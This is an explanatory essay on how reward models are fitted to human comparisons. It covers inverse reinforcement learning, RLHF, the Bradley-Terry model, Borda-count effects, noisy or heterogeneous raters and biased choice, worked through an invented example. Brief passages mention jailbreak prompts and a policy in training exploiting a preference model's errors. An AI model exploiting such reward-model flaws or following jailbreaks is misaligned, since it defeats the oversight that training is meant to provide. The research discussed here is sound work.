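# Can a reward model be grounded in human preferences without being identical to them?

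## What does it mean for a reward model to be grounded in preferences?

A reward model is a learned function that assigns a number to an outcome, an action or a piece of text, with higher numbers for better ones. Developers use reward models to train AI systems on tasks for which nobody can write a formula for success. They collect records of what people chose, or which of two options people said they liked better, and fit the reward model to those records. They then train a second system to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. OpenAI and Anthropic used this procedure for ChatGPT and Claude.

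People often describe a reward model as a model of human preferences, and sometimes of human values, because its scores come from human choices. These descriptions differ, and each can mean more than one thing. A reward model might be trained on people's choices but designed to measure something other than what those people prefer. It might also be designed to measure exactly what they prefer, in which case its scores could conflict with some of their choices, since people don't always choose what they prefer.

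### Two routes from people to a reward model

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. A reward function, r(s, a), gives a number for taking action a in state s. A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a when it is in state s. The best policy for a given reward function maximises the expected value of

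r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + …

where the discount factor β lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In chess the reward function is easy to state: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. It is much less clear, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, point out, how anyone would write one for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. Researchers in that position can get a reward function from people in two ways.

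In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) defined inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The researcher records which actions a person took in which states, assumes that the person was trying to maximise some reward function given their beliefs about where each action would lead, and searches for the reward function whose best policy comes closest to the record. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) contrast this with imitation learning, which copies the person's policy directly and doesn't need to assume that the person acted well. IRL needs that assumption, but the reward function it infers still applies in situations that the record does not contain. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million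 Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge behaviour instead of demonstrating it. Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time. An agent acted in a video game or robot simulation, and its policy trained on scores from a separate neural network. Contractors compared pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, selected by software and one to two seconds long, and marked one clip as better, the two as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. The neural network adjusted its scores to predict these judgements using the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one clip depends only on the difference between the two scores. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated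 robot a backflip, which few contractors could have demonstrated. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes how developers apply RLHF to language models. They first train the reward model on comparisons pooled from many crowdworkers, so that it can rate any piece of text, and then optimise the language model against it.

### Choice data, preference, value and the model

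Ana is an invented person who ends each day with either a book or her phone. Each morning for 100 days, she chooses what she will do that evening, and she picks the book 90 times. Late each evening she chooses again, and she picks the book 30 times. These 200 picks are the choice data. Ana's preference is her attitude of favouring one option over the other, which the picks may reveal imperfectly. The value of an evening with the book is how good it actually is for her, whether or not her preferences determine that. A reward model would be a function, fitted to the picks, that gives each option a score.

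Choice data can fail to show what a person prefers in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006, revised 2022) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation and sets out the case against identifying preferences with choices. People have preferences about things they cannot choose, such as winning a particular lottery prize. A complicated choice, such as what to study, depends on both what a person expects to result and how they evaluate that result, so the choice alone does not reveal the evaluation. A person can also choose without having a preference. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) discusses this possibility for options that differ in ways with no common measure. Someone who picks each of two such options half the time may find them incommensurable, find them equally good, or be unsure which is better, and their choices would look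 the same in all three cases.

The word "preference" also has more than one sense. Fanciullo's *On Sense and Preference* uses an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, in which Jill would like wine with dinner but drinks water because she promised her husband she would stay sober. Fanciullo calls her preference for wine genuine, since it reflects what attracts her, and her preference for water behavioural, since it reflects everything that moves her to act, including the promise. He ties behavioural preferences to choice and genuine ones to welfare. Ana's morning picks may be like Jill's choice of water, made because she thinks she ought to read more. They may equally show what she is really drawn to before she gets tired.

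People can also have preferences of either kind for things that aren't good for them. For example, people sometimes prefer to suffer a harm in someone else's place. Fanciullo notes that they can do so without being irrational, and that getting what they prefer may not leave them better off.

The word "value" is even less clear. Lambert observes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a value is a numerical estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning, but a moral or ethical principle in discussions of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend or as they should). Researchers do not always say which they mean. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), RLHF treats a deep moral commitment and a surface-level liking in the same way. OpenAI had the annotators for InstructGPT, a 2022 language model, consider helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness,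 then reduced their feedback to a single reward signal.

### How they came to run together

Inferring preferences from choices is older than machine learning. Economists once explained decisions by the pursuit of pleasure. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and argued that social scientists should confine themselves to rankings. In 1938, Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. In the simplest version of this approach, called revealed preference theory, a person ranks X at least as high as Y if they choose X from some set of options that also contains Y. Under an accompanying consistency condition, someone who picks X when Y is available should never pick Y and reject X when both are available.

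Ana fails that condition. The simple definition even makes her indifferent between book and phone, since she has picked each over the other, but indifference doesn't match her choices in the morning or in the evening. The usual remedy is to describe the options more fully. In an example from *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a person has no preference between a cup of coffee and a bottle of beer until someone specifies the time of day, the food and the weather. This helps less with Ana, because her morning and evening picks concern the same hour of the same evening and still conflict when what she will be doing is fully described. One could add the time of choosing to the description, but then almost any record of choices would be consistent, so consistency would no longer be evidence of anything.

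Economists have largely declined to follow Samuelson's definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and machine learning researchers did not really adopt it either. Like him, though, both use choices as evidence. Rawat and Rust show that IRL and dynamic discrete choice, a branch of econometrics, began independently and converged on similar mathematics for inferring preferences from sequences of choices, both assuming that people choose rationally. Christiano and colleagues treat their reward estimate as a latent factor that explains the rater's judgements, whereas Samuelson had hoped to do without hidden factors behind choices. Much of welfare economics also links preferences to well-being. Fanciullo describes a received view on which preferences determine choices and satisfying preferences makes people better off. Anyone who accepts both claims can treat a record of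 choices as a record of what is good for people.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines how often alignment researchers rely on something like this without saying so. The team started from four papers with more than 1,000 citations each, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and discarded those that used the term "value alignment" only in passing, which left 94. Two team members read each paper and answered a list of questions about it, most offering two opposed answers and a "not applicable". By their count, 79% of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by "values", 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and only 9% based values on principles.

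The 82% describes one large tradition and is probably too high for alignment research as a whole, because three of the four starting papers have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, and papers that cite them will tend to focus on preference data. Smart and colleagues put average agreement between annotators at around 85%, but the question-by-question figures they publish average about 70%. Two annotators agreed 51% of the time on whether a paper treats values as static or dynamic, and 53% of the time on whether its conception of values is "thin" (purely instrumental and calculative) or "thick" (descriptive and set in a social context). They agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, the source of the 79%, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and runs from 0 at chance level to 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.22. Agreement was higher on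 the question about preferences and principles, at 86% with a kappa of 0.47. Better annotation could change the 79% by a good many points, but it seems unlikely to show that most of these papers define value.

The choice between "revealed preferences" and "prescribed principles" raises a further difficulty. A researcher who thinks value consists only of preferences and one who thinks preferences are useful but fallible evidence of value would both be classified under "revealed preferences". Smart and colleagues, who build on an earlier critique of preference-based alignment by Zhi-Xuan and co-authors, interpret the heavy use of preference data as an implicit theory of value. That may be right for many of the 94 papers, but researchers can rely heavily on preference data and still hold quite different views of what the data are for.

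### Three ways of resting on preferences

A reward model can be grounded in preferences in the sense that choice data caused it to have the weights it has. The training algorithm adjusts the weights in response to the comparisons the developer supplies, so different comparisons would have produced different weights. This is true of nearly every reward model, and it doesn't count in the model's favour, because a contractor who always clicked on the left-hand clip would also cause a set of scores.

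Choice data can also justify the scores by giving someone good reason to accept them. Causing and justifying usually go together but need not. Suppose a programmer guesses, before seeing any of Ana's choices, that she favours the book in the morning by about nine to one, and her choices over the next 100 mornings match the guess. Those choices support the guess but did not produce it. How much support they give depends on the claim. They are excellent evidence of what Ana will pick tomorrow morning. They are weaker evidence of what she prefers, because that inference needs an assumption about how her picks relate to her attitudes. They are weaker still as evidence of what is good for her.

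Philosophers use "grounding" for something else, the non-causal relation in which one fact obtains in virtue of others. A claim of grounding in this sense concerns the value facts at which a model aims, and would be true or false even if nobody had ever built the model. It might be, for instance, that an evening with the book is good for Ana in virtue of her preferring it. If so, then a model that somebody trained entirely on her sleep records, with no choices anywhere in the data, could still aim at a fact that her preferences ground. (Some computer scientists use the word differently. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a "grounding function" is a list of scoring functions, one for each value, that measure how well an option such as a travel route accords with that value.)

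Two of Lambert's examples help distinguish these senses of grounding: a question about who is president of the United States, and a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. In either case, raters can compare two answers, and their comparisons can both cause and justify a model's scores. Raters' preferences don't make an answer about the president correct, but they might be what makes one goldfish poem better than another.

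### The target and the departures

A reward model is never literally identical to anyone's preferences, because a preference is a person's attitude and a reward model is a mathematical function, typically with a great many learned weights. Little follows from this difference alone. The function also scores clips and sentences that no one has ever compared. When a contractor judged two clips incomparable, Christiano and colleagues left that judgement out of the database, but their model still scored both clips. They also shifted the scores to an average of zero, because comparisons alone do not determine the scale's zero point. A model fitted to the pooled comparisons of many crowdworkers may not match any one worker's ranking. Lambert and colleagues accordingly describe the reward model as a target for optimisation, not as an accurate representation of human values.

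One can reasonably dispute whether a reward model's target, meaning whatever would make its scores correct, is the same as people's preferences. The training procedure does not settle this, since Christiano and colleagues used the same algorithm and form of data for two different targets. In one set of experiments, they took games and robot tasks that already had a reward function, hid it from the agent, and used it to measure how well the agent did. The contractors' comparisons were evidence about a score that existed independently of them, so a contractor who favoured the lower-scoring clip had made a mistake. For the backflip, there was no hidden score, and the researchers could only ask how well the result satisfied a person's wishes.

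The other dispute is whether a reward model can be justified in departing from the data. When a model ranks two options differently from the person who chose between them, the model may be wrong, or it may have identified a choice that doesn't reflect what the person prefers or what is good for them. If the task has a hidden game score, one can check the score to find out which.

There is no score to look up for Ana. A model fitted to all 200 of her picks would give the book a 60% chance, which matches neither her morning rate nor her evening rate. A model fitted to the evenings would rank the phone first, and one fitted to the mornings would rank the book first. A model that took the time of choosing as an input could reproduce both rates, but the designer of an app that can silence her phone at eleven at night would still have to decide which rate to act on. We can't tell from her choices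 whether the evening picks are lapses by a tired person, the morning picks express a flattering picture of herself that is easy to hold at breakfast, or she sincerely changes her mind every day and has no single preference for a model to get right.

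## How do many inconsistent comparisons become one score?

Most reward models that learn from comparisons rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. If option A has the score u(A) and option B has the score u(B), the probability that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

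Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance. The formula allows for some inconsistency, because even someone whose scores never change will sometimes pick the lower-scoring option, more often when the scores are close.

### Fitting the scores

A developer who fits this model looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The probability of the whole record, called the likelihood, is a product over all the comparisons:

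L(u) = ∏ P(winner over loser)

In practice developers minimise the loss, the average of −ln P(winner over loser), which has the same solution and is easier to compute. The loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, when the scores put every comparison at 50%, and would be 0 with perfect prediction.

The search starts from arbitrary scores. For each comparison, the software computes the probability p that the current scores give to the option the person actually picked. It then raises that option's score and lowers the other's, both in proportion to 1 − p, so a surprising choice moves the scores more than an expected one. It repeats this until the upward and downward pushes cancel. (In a neural network the software adjusts shared weights instead of separate scores, so one comparison also moves the scores of similar answers.) With only two options, the pushes cancel when the predicted rate equals the observed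 rate, which gives

u(A) − u(B) = ln(picks of A / picks of B)

Ana's evening picks put the book behind the phone, with a score gap of ln(30/70) = −0.85. Her morning picks put the book ahead, with a gap of ln(90/10) = 2.20. Pooling all 200 picks gives a gap of ln(120/80) = 0.41. This differs from the average of the two gaps because pooling averages how often Ana picks the book, not how far ahead the book is.

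The pooled gap reflects only that Ana picked the book 120 times out of 200. It leaves out the time of day, which is most of what there is to know about her picks. The pooled gap gives a loss of 0.673, barely better than the 0.693 of a coin toss, while separate gaps for mornings and evenings would lower the loss to 0.468. The pooled gap would also be 0.41 for someone who mildly favours the book at every hour but doesn't always pick it.

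### Choices that go in a circle

Some sets of comparisons don't fit any scores. Suppose raters prefer answer A to B two times in three, B to C two times in three, and C to A two times in three. A rate of two in three corresponds to a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. The first two comparisons therefore put A about 1.39 above C, but the third puts C about 0.69 above A.

The best fit gives all three answers the same score. With equal scores, the model predicts that each answer will win half of its comparisons overall. Each one does, since it wins two thirds of the time against one rival and one third against the other, so raising or lowering any one score would worsen the fit. Raters who tossed coins would produce the same three equal scores.

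Raters who are each consistent can still produce a cycle when their choices are pooled. If one rater ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, and each always chooses by their ranking, most of them will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A single person's choices can also form a cycle. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, attribute cycles in human preferences to different attributes dominating different comparisons.

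A cycle affects the fit only if the reward model treats the answers as different. A typical reward model converts a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes the score from that list, so two answers with the same embedding must get the same score. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) prove that a reward model's extra loss, compared with a predictor that knows every true win rate, is exactly the sum of two parts. The embedding loss comes from merging answers that raters treat differently, and the agreement cost comes from win rates that no set of scores could reproduce. A finer embedding reduces the embedding loss, but it can raise the agreement cost by separating answers that form cycles.

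Dong and colleagues tested this on synthetic data and on three real datasets: ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi, and human judgements of chatbot dialogues. As they added dimensions to the embedding, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

The split helps show where a misfit comes from, but I'd be careful about concluding that a reward model can distinguish between answers too finely. A finer embedding can always reproduce the scores that a coarser one allows, so with unlimited data and unrestricted fitting, it can't raise the total loss. In the three-answer cycle, for example, the best fit gives all the answers equal scores whether or not A and C are merged. Where the total loss does rise in the experiments, the more likely cause is how the scores were estimated.

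### Groups that the data do not record

Suppose 60% of raters value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10, and everyone always picks the answer they value more. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the fit puts A ahead by ln(60/40) = 0.41, the same gap as in Ana's pooled data. The fit ranks A higher even though B's mean value is 4 and A's is 0.6, because each pick shows which answer a rater values more but not by how much.

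Mistakes would help here. If the same raters chose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, with their own values as the scores, members of the larger group would pick A only 73% of the time, because they care so little. Members of the smaller group would almost always pick B, so A would win only 44% of comparisons and the fit would correctly put B ahead. Error rates reflect how much people care, but only up to a point. If the larger group valued A at 5, they would pick it more than 99% of the time, and A would come out ahead again despite its lower mean.

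Taking these means assumes that one person's 10 and another person's 1 are on the same scale. Inferring the scale from people's error rates assumes that people who choose more consistently also care more, which would be false of a careful rater with mild preferences.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. A rater's identity is hidden context when developers pool everyone's data. The time of day is hidden context in Ana's case, and the instruction a rater received is too, if some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The paper imagines a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on the applicants' comparisons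 makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which helps most users slightly and hurts poorer users a great deal.

They prove that fitting the Bradley-Terry model to such data ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. Fitting adjusts each option's score until its predicted wins, added up over all the alternatives, equal its actual wins. Predicted wins rise with the score, so options with more wins end up with higher scores.

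The proof assumes a finite set of options, unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and freedom to give each option any score. It also assumes a small penalty on large scores, because without it an option that always won would have no best finite score. The result covers only the order of the scores, not the gaps between them. Real reward models meet these conditions only roughly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites a further mismatch noted by Dai and Fleisig: an election has a fixed list of candidates, but language models produce answers from a vast, structured space, and the model changes as developers collect data.

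### What follows from a Borda count

Borda counts can rank an option first even though another option beats every rival head to head. Suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so its average win rate is 60%. B wins 40% of the time against A but always beats C, so it averages 70% and gets the top Borda score. Without the comparisons involving C, A would have come first. The three raters who favour A could also make it win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would cut B's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore warn that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

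The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives the developer shows people. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* with two equally large groups and three answers. One group values the answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average value, and it ranks above the first when the third makes up 2% of the alternatives, but below the first when the third makes up 4%. The problem remains even with unlimited comparisons. They derive these results for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and note that similar conclusions hold for RLHF.

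Borda counts can also favour options that nobody likes much. In another of their examples, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. The medium summary wins, although its average value is the lowest. That may be a reasonable compromise for a developer who wants to avoid annoying anyone, but it is the wrong answer for one who wants the highest average satisfaction. Shirali and colleagues found a similar pattern when they estimated rewards from 5,101 people's answers to a Pew survey question about buying an electric car. The average reward was highest for "not at all likely". The Borda count put "not too likely" first, although it was only the second or third choice of each political group.

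Shirali and colleagues prove that nobody can recover even the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons when there are at least two types of user and choice probabilities vary continuously with reward, because many different mixtures of people would produce the same data.

### Treating disagreement as error

A common way to handle inconsistent data is to work out which labels to trust. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) object that standard training treats a 3 to 2 vote the same as a 5 to 0 vote. They assume that each comparison has a hidden true preference, which may be a tie. They model each annotator with a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each label for each possible true preference.

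The procedure alternates between using the current tables to estimate the true preference in each comparison and using those estimates to update the tables. Once the estimates stabilize, an annotator's reliability is their average chance of giving the correct label. Training then gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree. Under the published formula, the weight never falls below one half, so an evenly split vote still has at least half the influence of a unanimous one.

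This calculation uses no outside record of the truth. If 60% of annotators like brief answers and 40% like thorough ones, the procedure can fit the data by treating the 40% as unreliable. Huang and colleagues write that they do not mean to force a single objectively correct answer, and they describe the hidden preference as a statistical summary of conflicting labels. This summary still determines which answer the language model learns to produce.

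Another approach looks for bad labels instead of unreliable people. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) matches each labelled answer to the reward model's predictions for answers with similar meanings. The matching leaves out a fixed share of the data, dropping the labels that fit their neighbours worst. The method assumes that similar answers deserve similar scores and that labels which break this pattern are probably wrong.

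To show how much noise there is, researchers ran label-checking software on five datasets. It flagged 3.58% of the labels in HelpSteer, 38.97% in HH-RLHF and 47.77% in SHP, which all have human annotators. These percentages are not measured error rates, because a flagged label may be correct. HH-RLHF combines comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness, so two labels can conflict even when both raters followed their instructions. The method also considers each answer's label on its own, so a decent answer that lost to an excellent one could look mislabelled.

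### Treating disagreement as difference

If people disagree because they want different things, a developer can try to model the differences. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose replacing each option's single score with a distribution of possible scores. In an experiment on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, the distributions were wide where the two aims conflicted. Penalising answers with wide distributions made the preference model much less likely to favour answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. The distributions show that people disagree about an answer, but they don't show what each person wants.

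Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) go further in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. They infer a hidden variable for each user and let the reward depend on it. This requires enough data from each person to infer the variable, and it works best if their tastes are stable. A model that assigned Ana a single value would pool her morning and evening comparisons again.

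Pairwise comparisons may not reveal which types of preference a population contains. Suppose half of one population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, even though everyone's middle choice is B in the first and A in the second. Asking people about all three answers at once would distinguish the two populations. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) therefore argue for collecting preferences over three options in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*.

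Knowing which labels came from the same person also helps. Shirali and colleagues show that two labels per person are enough to estimate how much people's rewards vary and partly correct for it. If every comparison has a label from every type of user, a method that trains the language model directly can find the policy with the highest average reward, but only by discarding every comparison on which the types disagree. The researchers prove that no such method can use the discarded comparisons, and conclude that a developer who wants to use them must train a separate reward model for each type.

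### Doing without scores

A general preference model takes two answers and returns the probability that people prefer one to the other. It doesn't score answers individually, so it can represent a cycle. With no highest score to aim for, developers look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which Raheja and Pochhi describe as a Nash equilibrium. In the three-answer cycle, this policy gives each answer a third of the time. If the three answers had equal scores instead, always giving A would look as good as any other policy, even though people prefer C to A two times in three.

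Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) argue in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* that this extra flexibility can make general preference models easier to exploit, meaning that a language model in training can more easily find answers that the preference model wrongly favours. They consider K answers whose true win rates follow from scores, with the same number of judgements for every pair. A general model must learn each pair separately, while a score-based model pools all the comparisons that involve an answer. The upper bound on the general model's largest error is greater than the score-based model's by a factor of order √K. For 100 answers and 95% confidence, their formulas give a factor of about six.

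This compares upper bounds, not observed errors, and it assumes that scores exist. If people's preferences really form cycles, a score-based model has errors that no amount of data will remove. Formenti and colleagues also trained five general preference models and tested them on 37,614 comparisons labelled by a language model. The average prediction of the five was wrong on 24.3% of the comparisons, and on 40.6% of the tenth where they disagreed most. Disagreement between models can therefore help locate errors, but this test doesn't show whether score-based models would have made fewer.

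### What people compare when they compare behaviour

All these methods also need an assumption about what people are judging. When raters compare clips of a robot or a game, developers usually assume that they add up the reward within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge clips by regret, or how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. If V(s) is the most reward an agent can still collect from state s, and actions have predictable results, then

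regret = V(start) − (reward in the clip + V(end))

Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal five steps away. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split. Walking towards the goal has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and walking away has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With these regrets, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

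The same choices then support different rewards. A developer who assumes summed reward must explain the preference for the first clip by giving its steps a higher reward. One who assumes regret can leave every step at −1, because the clip ends nearer the goal. The assumption also affects which reward functions the data can distinguish. Under summed reward, adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't change comparisons between clips of equal length. But it turns −1 into +1, and an agent that gains a point per step should avoid the goal for as long as it can. Under regret, the two reward functions predict different choices. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices based on regret identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one, while choices based on summed reward sometimes do not.

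They tested the idea on 1,812 choices by 50 people, whom they had first taught the rules and payoffs of a delivery game. On held-out choices, the regret model had a loss of 0.57 and the summed-reward model 0.62, compared with 0.69 for guessing. With training sets of roughly 18 to 90 choices, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often. With about 180 or more, both models always led to it. This is good evidence that people look beyond the reward inside a clip, at least in a small game whose payoffs they know. The regret model assumes that raters can recognise the best behaviour, which is less plausible in harder tasks. The two models are also equivalent when both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task, as two complete answers to one prompt arguably do.

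### Deciding what counts as noise

A 60% preference for answer A can mean at least two things. It can be the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers A, in which case the other 40% of annotators want something else and collecting more data will not resolve the disagreement. It can also be the probability that a single decision maker assigns to preferring A, in which case better evidence might reduce the uncertainty. Formenti and colleagues note the first meaning but argue that the second is the right one for normative purposes.

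The comparisons can look the same in both cases. A developer who treats the 40% as noise and trains the reward model to ignore it has decided that the score should represent one underlying preference that people report with errors. If the score should instead reflect how satisfied people are on average, or how many would accept an answer, the developer needs to keep some of that 40%.

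## How do methods allow for human error when they infer preferences from behaviour?

Ana may pick the phone in the evening because she prefers it, or because she is too tired to act on a preference for the book. Inferring preferences from behaviour therefore requires an assumption about how people's wants lead to their actions, because people with the same wants can plan differently, believe different things and make different mistakes.

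Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption a behavioural model, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. IRL works backwards from an observed policy to a reward function that could have produced it. No simple model can capture how people's preferences relate to their behaviour, so the assumed model will always be somewhat wrong. This error matters more to a developer who wants to know what Ana prefers than to one who only wants a machine that behaves as she does.

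### Perfect choice and noisy choice

The simplest behavioural model is that people always choose optimally. Let Q*(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, plus the discounted reward from acting as well as possible afterwards. An optimal person takes only actions with the highest Q* in their current state. Ng and Russell's original version of IRL made this assumption. Ana picks the phone on 10 mornings out of 100. Since the model doesn't allow for mistakes, it implies that the phone is exactly as good as the book, because otherwise she would never have picked it.

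Most later methods assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, which means that they choose each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a in state s) = e^(Q*(s, a)/T) / Σ e^(Q*(s, b)/T)

The sum is over all actions b available in s. With two options and T = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with Q* in place of the scores. The temperature T controls how often the person errs. If one action is worth 5 and another 4, a person with T = 0.2 takes the better one 99% of the time, a person with T = 1 takes it 73% of the time, and a person with T = 10 takes it 52% of the time. (Skalse and Abate write the formula with a multiplier in place of 1/T, so larger values of their parameter mean fewer errors.) Doubling both T and every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so we can infer the size of a person's rewards from their behaviour only relative to their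 temperature.

The formula relies on the slightly odd assumption that people may err now but value each action as if they would never err again. Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a traveller who can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several changes. A traveller who might miss a connection could sensibly take the direct train, even though one who never erred would take the faster route. The maximum causal entropy model, another common choice, avoids this problem by assuming that people maximise reward plus a bonus for keeping their behaviour random.

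Under the Boltzmann model, the best action in a state is always the one the person takes most often there, so the model can't represent an error that someone makes most of the time. If choosing the phone in the evening is a lapse for Ana, she lapses on 70 evenings out of 100, and a Boltzmann method that used only her evening choices would infer that she prefers the phone.

### Ana's reversal

Psychologists and economists have a standard explanation for reversals like Ana's. People seem to discount future rewards hyperbolically, so that a reward r after a delay D has the value

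r / (1 + kD)

where k sets how steeply the value falls. Suppose that k is 1 per day, the phone gives Ana a reward of 5 at once, and the book gives her 9 a day later, when she wakes up rested and glad that she read. In the evening, the phone is worth 5 and the book is worth 9/2 = 4.5, so she picks the phone. Half a day earlier, the phone is half a day away and worth 5/1.5 = 3.33, while the book is a day and a half away and worth 9/2.5 = 3.6, so she picks the book. Her ranking changes six hours before the evening, when both are worth 4. Neither reward has changed, only her distance from them.

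An exponential discounter multiplies a reward by the discount factor β for each day of delay. D days before the evening, the phone is worth 5β^D and the book is worth 9β^(D+1). The book is therefore worth 9β/5 times as much as the phone, however far away the evening is. The discounter prefers the book at both breakfast and bedtime if β is above 5/9, and the phone at both times if β is below 5/9.

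A method that assumes exponential discounting and Boltzmann choice, and attaches rewards only to the phone and the book, cannot explain both batches of Ana's picks. If it fixes β close to 1, it infers that she prefers the book and treats her 70 evenings with the phone as mistakes. If it instead fits β to her picks, it gets a value close to zero. Rewards half a day away are then worth almost nothing, so the method infers that Ana prefers the phone, is nearly indifferent in the morning, and picked the book on 90 mornings out of 100 by chance. The loss for this fit is 0.652, slightly lower than the 0.673 from pooling all her picks. Changing only the assumption about discounting therefore changes which option the method infers Ana prefers.

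Hyperbolic discounting correctly predicts the direction of the reversal, but the rewards of 5 and 9 don't fit Ana's rates. A temperature that matches the evening rate of 30% predicts that she will pick the book on only 61% of mornings. With a temperature of T = 1 and a discount rate of k = 1, rewards of about 21.6 for the phone and 41.4 for the book match both rates closely. With k = 2, rewards of about 11.3 and 31.5 match them just as well. The book is worth less than twice as much as the phone under the first pair of rewards and nearly three times as much under the second. Two rates cannot determine two rewards and a discount rate, so somebody would have to measure k separately, for example by offering Ana choices with many different delays.

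### Building the bias into the model

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) includes errors such as giving in to temptation and holding false beliefs in its model of behaviour. In one example, a simulated person walking to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop and goes in. An optimal planner who wanted a doughnut would have gone to a closer branch of the shop. The method considers many combinations of tastes, beliefs and ways of discounting future rewards, and gives more probability to those that better predict the observed route. It can therefore explain the doughnut as temptation and infer that the walker values the café more. Similarly, if someone walks to a closed restaurant because they thought it was open, the method can treat the trip as evidence that they like the food there.

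The researchers also asked human volunteers to interpret choices like these. Like the model, the volunteers attributed them to systematic departures from optimal behaviour. This is evidence that the model resembles the way people interpret each other, but weaker evidence that the inferences are correct, because the walkers were invented and had only the tastes the researchers gave them.

A modeller who assumes hyperbolic discounting must also decide whether the person knows they discount this way. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) use the example of a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step after that have a reward of 30. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1 per step, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so joining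 and exercising is better than going home. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. A naïve person joins and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never joins. A resolute person sticks to the plan and exercises. With exponential discounting, all three would behave the same way.

These differences affect what a method should infer. A naïve Ana would expect to keep to her morning choice, while a sophisticated Ana might ask someone to hide her phone. An observer who assumed that Ana was naïve could infer from this request that she dislikes having the phone, when she made it because she finds the phone so tempting.

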